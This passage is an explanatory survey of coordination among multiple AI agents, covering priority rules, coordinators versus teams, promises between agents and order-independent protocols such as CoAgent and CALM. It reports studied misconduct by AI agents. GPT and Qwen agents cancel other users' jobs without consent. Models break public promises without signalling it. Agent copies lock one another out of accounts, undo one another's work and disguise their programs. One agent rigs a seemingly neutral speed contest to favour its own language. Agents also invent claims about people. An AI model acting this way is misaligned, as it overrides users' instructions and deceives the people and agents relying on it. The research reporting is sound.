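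The corridor fails the condition because each robot's destination is the other's starting place. It would meet the condition if it had two side bays next to cell 1 and two next to cell 5, so that each robot started and finished in a bay of its own. Robot 1 would reach its bay in 6 steps, and Robot 2 could enter the corridor at step 6 and finish at step 11. Čáp and colleagues call a layout a "valid infrastructure" if a robot can travel between any two stopping places without passing through a third. Roads with parking spaces usually work this way, as do many offices and factories. *Multi-robot Path Planning in Well-formed Infrastructures* (2018) also describes such layouts as common. It proposes a planner that keeps the robots' routes and changes only their timing. The planner is extremely fast but may produce poor solutions.

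The revised planner also has drawbacks. It sometimes sends robots on a longer route to avoid a starting place they could safely have crossed. It also fails in some layouts that don't meet the condition, even though the ordinary method works there. For example, when two robots travel the same way along a corridor, the one behind may have to cross the starting place of the one in front. If the one behind has the higher rank, the revised planner fails to find a plan, though the robots could drive off together.

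Čáp and colleagues also show that the robots can plan without a central computer. Each robot broadcasts its plan and changes it only if it conflicts with a higher-ranked robot's plan. The top robot never has to change its plan. Each of the others has to adjust at most once more after all the robots above it have announced their final plans, so the messages eventually stop. For the same reason, ranking ends the loop between the agents that halve x and y. The proof for the robots assumes that every message arrives and that messages arrive in the order they were sent.

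### A tie-break between aircraft

Airliners use a priority rule to avoid colliding. TCAS II, an onboard collision-avoidance system, tracks nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend if one becomes a threat. According to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, it has been mandatory in US airspace since 1994 for civilian turbine-engined aircraft carrying more than 30 passengers. When both aircraft have the system, they must move in opposite directions, because they may still collide if both climb.

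The two systems usually identify the threat at slightly different times. The first to identify it chooses a direction that it expects to give enough separation, preferably without crossing the other aircraft's altitude. It then sends a message restricting the other aircraft to the opposite direction, and repeats it every second while the advice to the pilots lasts. If both systems identify the threat at the same moment, they may choose the same direction before either message arrives. If they do, the aircraft with the higher transponder address, which is unique to each aircraft, reverses its choice.

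This rule combines order of arrival with a fixed rank that applies only to ties. Ranking aircraft by address raises little concern about fairness, because both aircraft benefit from moving apart and neither gains much by choosing the direction. The fixed rank also determines which aircraft can change the decision. If their paths change, the aircraft with the lower address can reverse its direction once, and the other has to reverse too.

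The systems can coordinate perfectly and still fail if a pilot ignores the advice. In some encounters, two aircraft close in altitude both climbed or both descended because one pilot followed the advice and the other did not. A later version of the software recognises this pattern and can reverse the advice. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo* sets out international provisions, applicable from November 2022, for a successor, ACAS X.

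### Five ways to settle the same requests

A rule that rejects every conflicting request also removes the effect of order, but it may prevent every agent from proceeding. Under this rule, the ten-unit server would reject A, B and C because their requests don't all fit, and no job would run.

Chen and colleagues measured this effect. Besides testing every order of six agents' proposals, they ran 2,160 longer simulations in which scripted agents moved around a grid for up to 24 steps. In the doorway task, six agents had to get through a narrow opening. In the hub task, four agents had to visit the same central cell and return home. In the chain task, six agents moved in a line, and each could advance only if the one ahead did. They tested each rule 24 times in each of these set-ups.

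| Rule | Who wins a contested place | Doorway: agents that finished | Hub: agents that finished | Chain: average steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint rejection | Nobody | 31.3% | 0% | 3.2 |
| Sequential | The agent whose proposal comes first | 89.6% | 100% | 5.2 |
| Fixed ID | The agent with the lowest number | 91.7% | 100% | 3.2 |
| Random tickets | The agent with the best random rank | 90.3% | 100% | 3.2 |
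| Rotating slots | The agent whose turn it is to rank highest | 88.9% | 100% | 3.2 |

When scripted agents request the same cell, joint rejection refuses them all, but they may ask again at the next step. In the hub task, no agent completed its trip under this rule. At the doorway, the best and worst of the other four rules differed by only 4 of 144 agents. The sequential rule was slower in the chain because it blocked any agent whose turn came before the agent ahead had moved. The other rules processed all the proposals together and could advance the whole line at once.

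Only the sequential rule depends on the order in which requests arrive. If software applies it to language-model agents' requests as they come in, a model that answers faster gets more of the contested places, even if no agent's preferences have changed. The other rules remove this advantage, though drawing new random tickets can change the winner.

None of the rules eliminated long waits. At the doorway, 68.8 percent of agents under joint rejection failed to move eight or more times in a row. The figure was lowest under the sequential rule, at 4.2 percent, and was between 6.9 and 8.3 percent under the three rankings. Random tickets give every agent the same odds in each draw, but an agent can still lose repeatedly.

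The rankings didn't always allow as many moves as possible. In 120 random situations, the agents could have made at most 495 moves in total. The three rankings each allowed 487 or 488, joint rejection 465 and the sequential rule 451. A ranking can fall short when the winner of a cell has nobody behind it and the loser has a line of agents waiting to follow. Letting the loser go first would have allowed more agents to move.

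Chen and colleagues also found a fault in the older version of their software. Four agents asked for places on an object that could hold between one and four. The software checked each request against the same starting state, so every request passed. It overbooked the object in all 72 cases where the agents outnumbered the places. Under joint rejection, nobody got a place in those cases. The sequential rule filled every place without overbooking.

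All these results come from scripted agents. A language-model agent might wait or choose another route after a refusal, which would make joint rejection less harmful. But copies of one model might also step back together and then try again together. Chen and colleagues began a test with language models at a bottleneck, but the model service failed after six steps, only one of which involved two agents competing for the same cell.

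## Coordinators, team leads and promises between agents

A priority rule applies the same test to every request, but an agent that reads all the requests together can also look for a better combination. On the ten-unit server, for example, the agent could ask whether A's job would run on five units, which would make room for B.

### One agent for everyone, a lead, or equals

A coordinator is a single agent that receives every user's request and decides for all of them. It has all the facts in one context and never waits for another agent's reply. But users have to trust it with information they might prefer to keep private, and no other agent argues for a user whose request it drops. If it fails, everyone loses service at once. If each agent crashes independently in 2 percent of sessions, four users who share a coordinator all lose service 2 percent of the time. With four separate agents,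 at least one user loses service 7.8 percent of the time, but all four almost never do. The average number of users affected is the same in both cases.

Separate agents that talk as equals can keep their users' information private and put their own users first. But they have to discover conflicts by exchanging messages, and none of them has the job of settling those conflicts. A lead, an extra agent that directs the others, can take on that job while each user keeps a separate agent. However, the lead knows only what the others report, and someone has to appoint it.

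Paliskara and colleagues compared these arrangements in 77 scenarios, 74 of which they plan to release as a benchmark called MAMUBench. They also tested silent teams, whose agents can't send messages.

| Setting | What the users share | Users | Scenarios | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | An overnight allowance for running jobs | 4, 8 or 16 | 25 | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible |
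| Merge queue | One or two machines that test code before a release | 4 | 3 | Value of the changes merged in time, compared with the best plan |
| Clinic | A fully booked calendar | 17 to 52 | 24 | Share of urgent patients booked in time, with any displaced patient rebooked |
| Personal assistants | A food order or a booking | 4, 8 or 16 | 25 | Whether the result honours one user's explicit request |

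The models were Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 from Anthropic's Claude family, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max. Only the two Claude models ran in the merge queue, and Qwen is missing from the personal-assistant results. Most combinations of model, scenario and arrangement ran at least 20 times.

### An overnight token budget

In one scenario, four users, Nadia, Viktor, Omar and Rosa, have 92 jobs that start automatically in the evening. The jobs need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. If nobody intervened, the tokens would run out after about five hours with the typical job a third done, and unfinished jobs score nothing.

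The users had already told their agents much of what a good plan required. Rosa had said her 90 million tokens' worth of work could wait until Friday, and Omar had said to drop as many of his routine checks as necessary. If their agents had cancelled those jobs, demand would have fallen to 126 million tokens, and all of Nadia's jobs and half of Viktor's would have fitted.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
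|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Team of equals | 30% | 12% |
| Silent team | 7% | 2% |

Larger teams did worse, partly because a smaller share of their members took part. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that ever tried to change a job fell from 82 to 25 percent with GPT-5.6-sol and from 66 to 10 percent with Sonnet 5. A Sonnet team of sixteen therefore averaged about 1.6 active members, compared with 2.6 in a team of four. Low participation, late starts and tokens spent on unfinished jobs all correlated with lower scores. Paliskara and colleagues suggest that no agent took responsibility for setting priorities.

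Some agents took on too much responsibility instead. The software let any agent cancel any job, and GPT and Qwen agents stopped other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents averaged 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did it. Runs with these cancellations usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a score for the whole group can reward behaviour that users would resent.

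Adding a lead raised the Claude teams' scores at every team size, by between 13 and 57 percentage points. The lead helped both when it alone could change jobs and when it could only give advice. When Paliskara and colleagues also told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. But they told every lead to put the budget where it would do the most good per token and not to aim for equal shares, while they told the coordinator only to do its best for everyone. The comparison therefore can't show that a lead is better than a coordinator with the same instructions.

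### A lead without a plan

In the merge queue, each of four users wants a code change tested and merged before a release. In the hardest scenario, one machine has 105 minutes to run tests that need 130. The best plan merges a security fix and two other repairs and leaves out a formatting feature that nobody needs until later in the month. The queue processes changes in order of arrival, so if the formatting feature starts early, it can take the place of a more important change.

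Across the three scenarios, teams of equals achieved 81 percent of the best plan's value with Opus 5 and 78 percent with Sonnet 5, compared with 92 and 93 percent for coordinators. Coordinators merged the more valuable change first in at least 97 percent of pairs, while teams of equals did so in 19 to 49 percent. A random order would put the more valuable change first in half of pairs on average.

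The hardest scenario shows what a lead needs in order to help.

| Arrangement in the hardest scenario | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Team of equals | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Lead and team told the order of priority | 45% | 67% |
| The same, and the lead drops the last change at once | 95% | 96% |
| Team of equals told the order of priority | 97% | 67% |
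| The same, and the last change's agent stands down at once | 83% | 95% |

A lead without guidance made matters worse, perhaps because waiting for its decisions used up time on the machine. With a stated order and a cut line, which rules out the last change from the start, teams with a lead averaged 97 percent over the three scenarios for both models. Teams of equals did about as well with only the order for Opus 5, and with both the order and the cut line for Sonnet 5. Each result with a stated order comes from four or five runs per scenario, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

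The coordinator never received the order of priority and had to infer what mattered from the users' messages, whereas a release manager told the successful teams. These results are therefore stronger evidence about the value of a clear decision than about who should carry it out.

### Facts split between callers

In the clinic, an urgent patient can get an appointment only if an agent moves a routine one. In one scenario, a man on the blood thinner warfarin calls one agent to postpone next week's blood test. His daughter calls another about her inhaler and mentions that a dentist has just put him on an antibiotic. The antibiotic can interfere with warfarin, so he needs the test that day, but this is clear only from the two calls together.

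| Model | Coordinator, facts together | Team, facts together | Coordinator, facts scattered | Team, facts scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

Scattering the facts hurt most teams badly and also hurt some coordinators, but it barely affected the Opus 5 team. When the Opus 5 team missed patients under scattered facts, some agent had all the facts by the end in 80 percent of cases. The agents usually failed to act on them and booked a later date rather than move a routine appointment. Missing information mattered more with Sonnet 5, where one agent had all the facts for only 47 percent of the missed patients.

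Teams that couldn't send messages did at least as well as teams that could with every model except GPT-5.6-terra. With Opus 5, teams without messaging succeeded in 81.0 percent of cases, compared with 69.5 percent for teams with it. Agents without messaging could still read one another's patient notes and see the calendar. Sending a message ended an agent's turn, so an agent that consulted a colleague before booking may have lost time or the slot.

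Paliskara and colleagues then told every agent in the talking teams not to pass an urgent patient to an alternative such as a waiting list, to act on information about a patient even if it came from another caller, and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent with Opus 5 and from 65.3 to 91.8 percent with Sonnet 5. The coordinators scored 84.3 and 74.2 percent without these instructions, which might have helped them too.

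### Orders placed before the messages arrive

In one of the personal-assistant scenarios, four colleagues share a dinner order with a limit of $92. Darius has coeliac disease, and his notes ask the team not to spend the budget on expensive certified gluten-free dishes for him, because two plain side dishes will do. Honouring this request brings the bill to $91.90. When the agents work as a team, only Darius's agent has his notes, while a coordinator can open every user's food and health files.

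Coordinators honoured the request in 88 percent of runs with Opus 5 and 75 percent with Sonnet 5, compared with 44 and 37 percent for teams of equals. In 94 to 99 percent of completed runs across the four models, someone had sent the request to the ordering agent before it placed the order. But the request was in that agent's context when it placed the order in only 47 to 67 percent of runs, because a message enters an agent's context only when the agent's next turn begins.

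A software check that blocks an agent from placing an order while that agent has unread messages dealt with much of this problem. Paliskara and colleagues tested the check by repeating Claude runs that had failed.

| Change | Failed Opus 5 runs that now succeeded | Failed Sonnet 5 runs that now succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order while messages are unread | 73.1% | 62.3% |
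| The same, plus notes on each person's items and sign-off by each agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

In the first row, many failed runs succeeded on a second attempt with nothing changed, which shows how much chance contributes. Giving one agent the checkout button made no difference, because that agent could also press it too early.

Written rules helped less than coordinators did. Under house rules to consult everyone and leave other people's items alone, success in new runs rose to 58 percent for Opus 5 and 61 percent for Sonnet 5. But agents made over 90 percent of the harmful edits to other users' items before any message from those users' agents. Agents also made unsupported claims about people, such as invented preferences, in more than half of the Claude runs.

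### Limits of the comparison

Several choices in the study favoured coordinators. In the token-budget test, the coordinator started with a summary of all four users' needs, which someone in a real office would have to write. During development, Paliskara and colleagues kept clinic scenarios in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed about 80 percent of the time. This helps separate poor coordination from tasks that are too hard, but it also selects for tasks that suit one agent.

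Other AI models wrote much of the material and judged part of it. Claude models decided whether an agent had consented to interference and whether a claim was invented, and the researchers did not check those judgements against people's. When the researchers changed their scores for jobs and code changes but kept the order of importance, coordinators still beat teams in almost all the same scenarios. Cost limits wider testing, because one pass through the 74 benchmark scenarios with an Opus 5 team uses about 3.4 billion tokens.

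Teams that share a single goal have mixed results too. In *MAC-Bench*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four multi-agent systems and a single agent 48 tasks whose parts depend on one another. One of the systems made slightly more progress than the single agent, and the other three made much less. No system completed more than three tasks. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues report that teams can get more done in areas like coding, but can also act in misaligned ways as a group even when developers have trained each agent to be aligned.

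### When a promise settles the outcome

Agents without a coordinator can still plan if they can rely on one another's promises. A commitment is a promise about future action that other agents rely on. Suppose A and B agree that A will use the ten-unit server tonight and B will use it tomorrow. B's user gives up a job worth 8 tonight in return for tomorrow's turn. But A can still send its request first tomorrow and shut B out. The promise determines what happens tomorrow only if both agents understand it in the same way, someone can check whether it is kept, and an agent would lose more than it gained by breaking it.

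Agents built on different models may interpret promises differently. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had agents write a private plan, make a public announcement and then act, over ten rounds of six games. Some models treated announcements as binding, while others treated them as cheap talk, statements that commit nobody to anything. The resulting gaps in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another, so honesty in one setting is weak evidence of honesty in another.

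Agents often break promises when there is no penalty for doing so. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that nine leading models broke their public promises in about 56.6 percent of scenarios in one-off games. Some of these broken promises benefited the other players. Agents running on most of the models gave no sign in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

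A's user would gain 9 by breaking the deal over the server, so a withdrawal penalty of 5 would not deter A. The operator can instead make it impossible for A to break its promise by recording tomorrow's units as B's and refusing A's request for them.

A promise is also worthless if the agent can't carry it out. *Empty Commitments* (2026) separates this problem from ordinary promise-breaking, because the agent was already unable to keep the promise when it made it. For example, an agent that runs only when someone writes to it might promise to check the server at noon, but it won't be running then unless someone sends it a message.

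Even a sound promise can fail if the agent lets the wrong person cancel it. According to *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), only the person to whom the agent made the promise should be able to cancel it, whatever anyone else's rank. In simulated workplace chats, larger models dropped promises when anyone directly told them to, while smaller ones kept promises even after the right person had released them. Stating the rule made agents less likely to defer to the wrong people. To recognize when the right person had released them, agents also needed a record of who had promised what to whom, which an agent can keep for itself.

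### Coding agents that depart from their agreements

Promises between coding agents are hard to check because each agent usually works in its own copy of the code. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 652 tasks based on real open-source projects. In each task, two agents add different features to the same code and can message each other at any time. The features are compatible but usually require changes to overlapping code. Software then merges the agents' work and runs the tests for both features.

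Pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25 percent of tasks, roughly half as often as a single agent that built both features. Messages between the agents reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly increase success. In one case, the agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use.

On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. If each added agent also added a feature that could fail, success would fall somewhat even without coordination problems. But if features failed independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, success would be about 57 percent with three agents and 47 percent with four, so independent failures don't explain the whole drop.

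To find the causes, Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed runs.

| Main cause | Share of the 50 runs |
|---|---|
| An agent ignored what its partner had said it was doing | 42% |
| An agent did not do what it had promised, or its promise could not be checked | 32% |
| The agents failed to exchange information or answer questions | 26% |

In one run, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had finished. Its partner relied on this, but the check was missing from the merged code. The partner had no access to the agent's copy of the code, so it could not verify the report. The 32 percent therefore covers both broken promises and promises too vague or hidden to verify, and it is not a rate of deliberate deception.

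Successful pairs made promises that were easier to verify. They named exact lines and files, and both agents confirmed who would do what. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents also paste the relevant code into their messages and test the combined work before declaring it finished. *AECP* (2026) proposes software that records agents' commitments and checks the code against them.

The models in these tests date from 2025, and newer ones have fewer conflicts, though sometimes because they avoid working together. In Anthropic's game-building test, which used groups of up to 80 agents, Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview got most of their changes merged but largely kept to their own files. Of the five models tested, only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and got a high proportion of its changes merged.

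### Three incompatible orders

Agents can keep every promise to one another and still fail their users if the users' instructions conflict. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one server program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Anthropic tested each model in 120 runs of up to four hours each.

With every model, agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They undid one another's work, locked one another out of accounts and disguised their own programs. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups.

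| Ending | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locks the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent give up |
| Truce | All the agents agree to stop or to settle the matter in another way |
| Unsettled | The conflict continues until time runs out |

With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. These categories record only how a run ended, so they can leave out earlier use of force. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force and only later restored the others' access and made peace. Anthropic notes that more capable models can also take forceful action faster.

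Many truces ended with agents removing their harmful code, explaining the conflict and asking a person to intervene. In several Mythos 5 runs, though, the agents settled the conflict themselves with a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. In one of these runs, the agent whose assigned language was Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents stopped following their users' instructions.

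Whether this counts as success depends on whom the agents are supposed to serve. The contest stopped the damage and left a working program, but only one user got the requested language. One user also gets what they asked for when an agent prevails by force, and no user does when the agents call a truce and all stop. Counting satisfied users would rank the truce last, even though it leaves the decision with the people entitled to make it.

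Speed may also have been the wrong test. A user might have chosen Go because the company's engineers know it, and a faster Rust program would not help that user. The losing agents had the authority to stop and report the conflict, but their instructions did not let them give up their users' choice. If only the person who received a promise can release an agent from it, a rival agent can't release that agent from its user's order.

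A coordinator with all three orders would have seen the contradiction before writing any code. It could not have satisfied everyone either, but it could have asked the users which language they wanted.

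## Making the result independent of the order of events

Only the users can settle a conflict between incompatible instructions. When the tasks are compatible and only their timing causes trouble, software can limit how much the order of events affects the result. It can offer one of three guarantees, from weakest to strongest: serializability, a serial order fixed in advance, or confluence.

### Three guarantees on one server

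Suppose the ten-unit server handles each request by looking up the balance and then recording a new one. If it looks up the balance for both A and B before recording anything, it finds ten free units each time and hands out eleven. Serializability rules this out, because no serial order grants both requests. It still allows either one to be granted, so the result may change from run to run. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) makes the same point about Paxos, a protocol that lets several machines agree on one order of events. The machines agree within a run, but another run may produce a different outcome.

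Fixing the serial order in advance removes this freedom. A and C run every time, whichever request arrives first, if the operator decides before launch that the result must match running A, then B, then C.

A system is confluent if every schedule gives the same result, so nobody has to choose an order. The ten-unit server isn't confluent if it serves requests as they arrive, but a fifteen-unit server is, because all three requests fit.

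| Guarantee | Possible results for the same three requests |
|---|---|
| None | A with C, B with C, or more units handed out than exist |
| Serializability | A with C, or B with C |
| Serial order fixed as A, B, C | A with C |
| Confluence (needs fifteen units) | A, B and C all run |

Confluence covers only the final result. Hellerstein and Alvaro point out that it does not guarantee that a value is recent when a program reads it.

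### Locking and retrying

Databases have two classic ways to guarantee serializability. Under two-phase locking, an agent takes a shared lock before each read and an exclusive lock before each write. In the version that Lyu and colleagues tested, an agent keeps all its locks until it finishes. If A and B conflict over a file and A gets the lock first, B can't use that file until A has finished. B can't come before A on any other file they conflict over, because B would then have had to finish before A. A therefore comes first in all their conflicts, as it would if it had finished before B started.

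In optimistic concurrency control, an agent works through its task without locks while software records the version of each item it reads and keeps its writes in a private buffer. At the end, the software checks whether anyone has changed those items. If nobody has, all the writes take effect together. Otherwise the software discards them and the agent starts again. Khan's S-Bus makes a similar check each time an agent saves an edit to a shared text.

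An agent that reasons for minutes makes others wait that long for its locks, and restarting it can waste even more time. Suppose that once every ten minutes, on average, another agent changes something it has read. A ten-minute task then finishes without such a change 37 percent of the time, so it needs 2.7 attempts on average, or about 27 minutes. A thirty-minute task needs about 20 attempts, or ten hours.

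Splitting the longer task into three ten-minute parts that each save their work would cut this to about 82 minutes. Yang and colleagues list smaller units of work as an option for designers, but note that they add overhead. Other agents can also change things between the parts, so the task as a whole may no longer be serializable.

Optimistic control and locking are both harder to use when agents act on the outside world. Optimistic control needs a buffer, but a command to a live cluster takes effect immediately, and the agent has to see the effect before it can continue. Locking needs no buffer, but to break a deadlock the software has to stop one agent and undo its writes. This is possible when the agent has changed a value in a database, but not when it has sent an email.

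### Ranks, notices and undo

CoAgent relies on a language model's ability to judge whether a change matters to its plan and repair only the affected part, which ordinary database programs cannot do.

The software gives each agent a rank at launch, and the result must be the same as if the agents had run one at a time in rank order, starting with rank 1. Every tool declares which objects it reads and writes. For each object, the software keeps a history of the writes in rank order.

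When an agent reads an object, it gets the value left by its own writes and those of earlier-ranked agents. The software hides the writes of later-ranked agents, even if they have already happened. For a file, the software can use a saved copy. It can't copy a set of running programs, so it saves a new list of them after each change and returns the one the agent should see. For a complicated database query, it may have to undo the later-ranked writes before running the query.

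An agent doesn't wait for earlier-ranked agents to finish, so a value it has read may still change. If an earlier-ranked agent changes it, the software adds a notice with the new value to the later agent's context before that agent's next step. The later agent then decides whether to keep its work or correct part of it. Notices go only from earlier ranks to later ones, so two agents can't keep invalidating each other's work, as the pair halving x and y did.

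Writes take effect immediately, so an earlier-ranked agent may write to an object after a later-ranked one. If the later-ranked agent's write was blind (made without reading the object first), it would have replaced the earlier-ranked agent's write in a serial run, so the software only adds the earlier-ranked agent's late write to the history. Otherwise, the software undoes the later-ranked writes before making the late one. Each tool therefore saves what it needs to undo its writes, such as a copy of a database it is about to delete. The software holds back actions that can't be undone, such as payments and emails, until every earlier-ranked agent has finished.

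For example, A, B and C could have ranks 1, 2 and 3 on the ten-unit server while their requests arrive in the order B, C, A.

| Step | Event | Who holds units afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B asks for 5 units and gets them | B |
| 2 | C asks for 4 units and gets them | B and C |
| 3 | A asks for 6 units, so the software takes back C's and B's units and serves A | A |
| 4 | B asks again, but only 4 units are free | A |
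| 5 | C asks again and gets 4 units | A and C |

The result matches the order A, B, C, but B loses units it had already received, along with any unfinished work. An undo also can't erase what B's user has already seen. A later-ranked agent can't treat its success as final until every earlier-ranked agent has finished, so it has to wait for the slowest of them before sending an email.

### Three assumptions and a proof

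Lyu and colleagues prove that once every agent has finished and no notices remain unread, the result is what a serial run in rank order would have left. They make three assumptions:

- Each agent would complete its task if it ran alone from a suitable starting point, and every serial order provides one.
- Agents act on shared state only through registered tools, which stay within their declared reads and writes, and each agent takes in every notice before its next action.
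- An agent that receives a notice judges correctly whether the change matters and redoes exactly the work that depended on the old value.

The proof uses a diagram with an arrow from one agent to another whenever a step of the first comes before a conflicting step of the second. If the arrows form no loop, the run matches a serial order. In the uncoordinated canary run, the arrows formed a loop because the repair agent listed the services before the release agent added the canary, and the release agent read geo's image before the repair agent changed it.

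A real CoAgent run also contains notices and writes that the software later undoes, so Lyu and colleagues compare it with an imaginary run. In the imaginary run, every write happens once, in its agent's place in the rank order, and every read returns the correct value for that place. The real run ends in the same state because the software has put the writes in order and every notified agent has corrected its work as if it had read the right value. In the imaginary run, every arrow goes from an earlier rank to a later one. A loop would need an arrow from a later rank to an earlier one, so no loop is possible and the run matches the serial order set by the ranks.

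### Results on ten pairs of tasks

Lyu and colleagues tested the protocol on the ten pairs of conflicting tasks they also used to test locking. Half the pairs ran in a simulated office and half on a live cluster. Each pair ran ten times under each method, with agents built on DeepSeek v4 flash, a low-cost model.

| Method | Average speed compared with a serial run | Time in the canary case | Was the canary correct? |
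|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 1 | 50.2 s | Yes |
| No coordination | About 1.5 | 31.8 s | No |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 | 53.1 s | Yes |
| Optimistic retry | 0.93 | 63.7 s | Yes |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 32.8 s | Yes |

Uncoordinated agents were fastest but produced a correct result in only 13 percent of runs. CoAgent was almost as fast, and its success rate was about 5 percent below the serial rate. CoAgent used 1.15 times as many tokens as a serial run. Optimistic retry used 1.83 times as many, because it restarted an agent almost once per run on average.

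In the canary case, the release agent began by listing the whole cluster, so under optimistic retry each of the repair agent's three fixes conflicted with that list. The release agent had to start over and lost about 32 seconds of work, although only the canary's image was wrong. With CoAgent, the release agent was notified that geo's image had changed, read the image again and corrected that one setting, finishing 6.4 seconds after the repair agent's change.

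The test checked only part of what CoAgent is meant to guarantee. It counted a run as correct if the result matched either serial order, so it measured serializability but not whether the result followed the ranks. It also never had more than two agents working at once.

### When an assumption holds most of the time

In five of CoAgent's 100 runs, an agent received a notice and misjudged whether it mattered. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 11 percent. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make this mistake less often.

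Even a small error rate adds up in a larger team. If every pair of agents had an independent 5 percent chance of such a mistake, a team of five, with ten pairs, would avoid all mistakes 60 percent of the time. A team of ten, with 45 pairs, would do so only 10 percent of the time. If a better model cut the risk to 0.5 percent per pair, the team of ten would avoid all mistakes 80 percent of the time. Real pairs may share little or nothing, so these figures only illustrate how the risk grows.

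A theorem whose assumption sometimes fails still narrows down what can go wrong, though it doesn't guarantee a correct result. CoAgent keeps the writes in rank order without relying on the model's judgement. If the tools' declarations are complete, an operator looking for the effects of a conflict can concentrate on the notices that agents dismissed. A person could review those notices before the software releases a held payment.

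Incomplete declarations are harder to catch, because if a tool changes an object that its declaration omits, the software sends no notice and the log contains nothing to review. Such omissions are easy to make, since one command to a cluster can set off changes to objects it doesn't name. In CoAgent, another language-model agent can write the tools and their declarations, and it produced 25 tools over a series of 71 cluster tasks. Incomplete tracking also affected Khan's S-Bus, which detected only about a quarter of the items that agents used in a given step. CoAgent reduces this problem by denying agents a general command line, but it can't track something an agent learned outside the registered tools.

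Agents also fail when they run alone. A single agent using CoAgent's tools completed 63 of the 71 tasks in that series. A serializable run can reproduce these failures.

### Operations that need no order

Some operations need neither ranks nor locks because they commute. If four agents each add a file name to a set, the final set is the same regardless of the order in which they add them. Adding the same name twice also changes nothing. If the agents work on separate copies, software can combine them by keeping every name that appears in any copy.

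Hellerstein and Alvaro describe how Amazon used this idea for shopping carts stored on several servers. The order of adding and deleting the same item matters, because the item stays in the cart only if the addition comes last. The servers can instead keep a growing set of additions and another of deletions, and merge them in any order. Checkout still depends on order, because a server may process it before some of the changes have arrived. One solution is for the customer's browser to send a list of all its earlier changes with the checkout request, so that each server can wait until it has them all.

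Conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs) let each agent update its own copy of the data without asking anyone. Copies that have received the same updates match, regardless of the order in which the updates arrived. For example, a shared tally can keep a separate total for each agent that only increases, and merge two copies by taking the larger figure for each agent. If one copy shows that A has taken 6 units and another shows that B has taken 5, the merged copy shows both figures.

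That merged copy also shows that the ten-unit server has handed out eleven units, even though the agents' records agree. Agents can record what they have taken in any order, but whether enough is left depends on what everyone else has taken. Spending from a capped budget has the same problem.

According to the CALM theorem, short for "consistency as logical monotonicity", a program can produce consistent results without coordination exactly when it is monotonic. A program is monotonic if extra input never removes anything from its output. That is, if S and T are sets of inputs and S ⊆ T, then P(S) ⊆ P(T), where P gives the program's output. Coordination here means messages that machines would have to exchange, even if one of them already held all the data, to confirm that nothing else is coming.

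Hellerstein and Alvaro illustrate the difference with two tasks on a network of machines. To detect a deadlock, a machine looks for a loop of programs waiting for one another. Once it has found a loop, further reports can only reveal more loops, so it can announce the deadlock immediately. To delete unused data, a machine has to know that nothing on the network still refers to that data. A late report could show a remaining reference, so the machine has to check with all the others first.

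Choosing the most valuable jobs for the ten-unit server is not monotonic, because a new request can displace a job that was already chosen. If only B has asked, B's job runs. When A's request arrives, A's job becomes the best choice and B's is dropped. The one-minute window described earlier solves this by closing the list of requests before anyone decides.

*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the theorem to systems that allow several correct results. Such a system needs no coordination if all the allowed results can grow into a common one as more input arrives. For example, two partial lists of network routes can be combined because their union is also a valid list. But if the allowed results are two serial orders, A before B and B before A, no later result can contain both, so some part of the system has to choose one and permanently rule out the other.

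Hellerstein recommends making such choices early, so that later stages don't have to make them again. CoAgent follows this approach by using ranks to set the agents' serial order early. The agents still exchange information, but they never have to negotiate over who goes first.

Avoiding coordination can save a lot of time. Hellerstein and Alvaro cite storage systems that spent up to 90 percent of their time waiting for coordination. When a task is not monotonic, an operator can sometimes let conflicts happen and compensate the loser. For example, a shop may sell the last item twice and send one buyer an apology with a coupon. On the ten-unit server, the operator would tell B's user that the job has to wait and perhaps give it priority the next evening.

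Even when shared data merges to the same result in any order, language-model agents may act differently depending on when they read it. The operator can make them wait until every contribution has arrived, but this requires the coordination that order-independent merging avoids.

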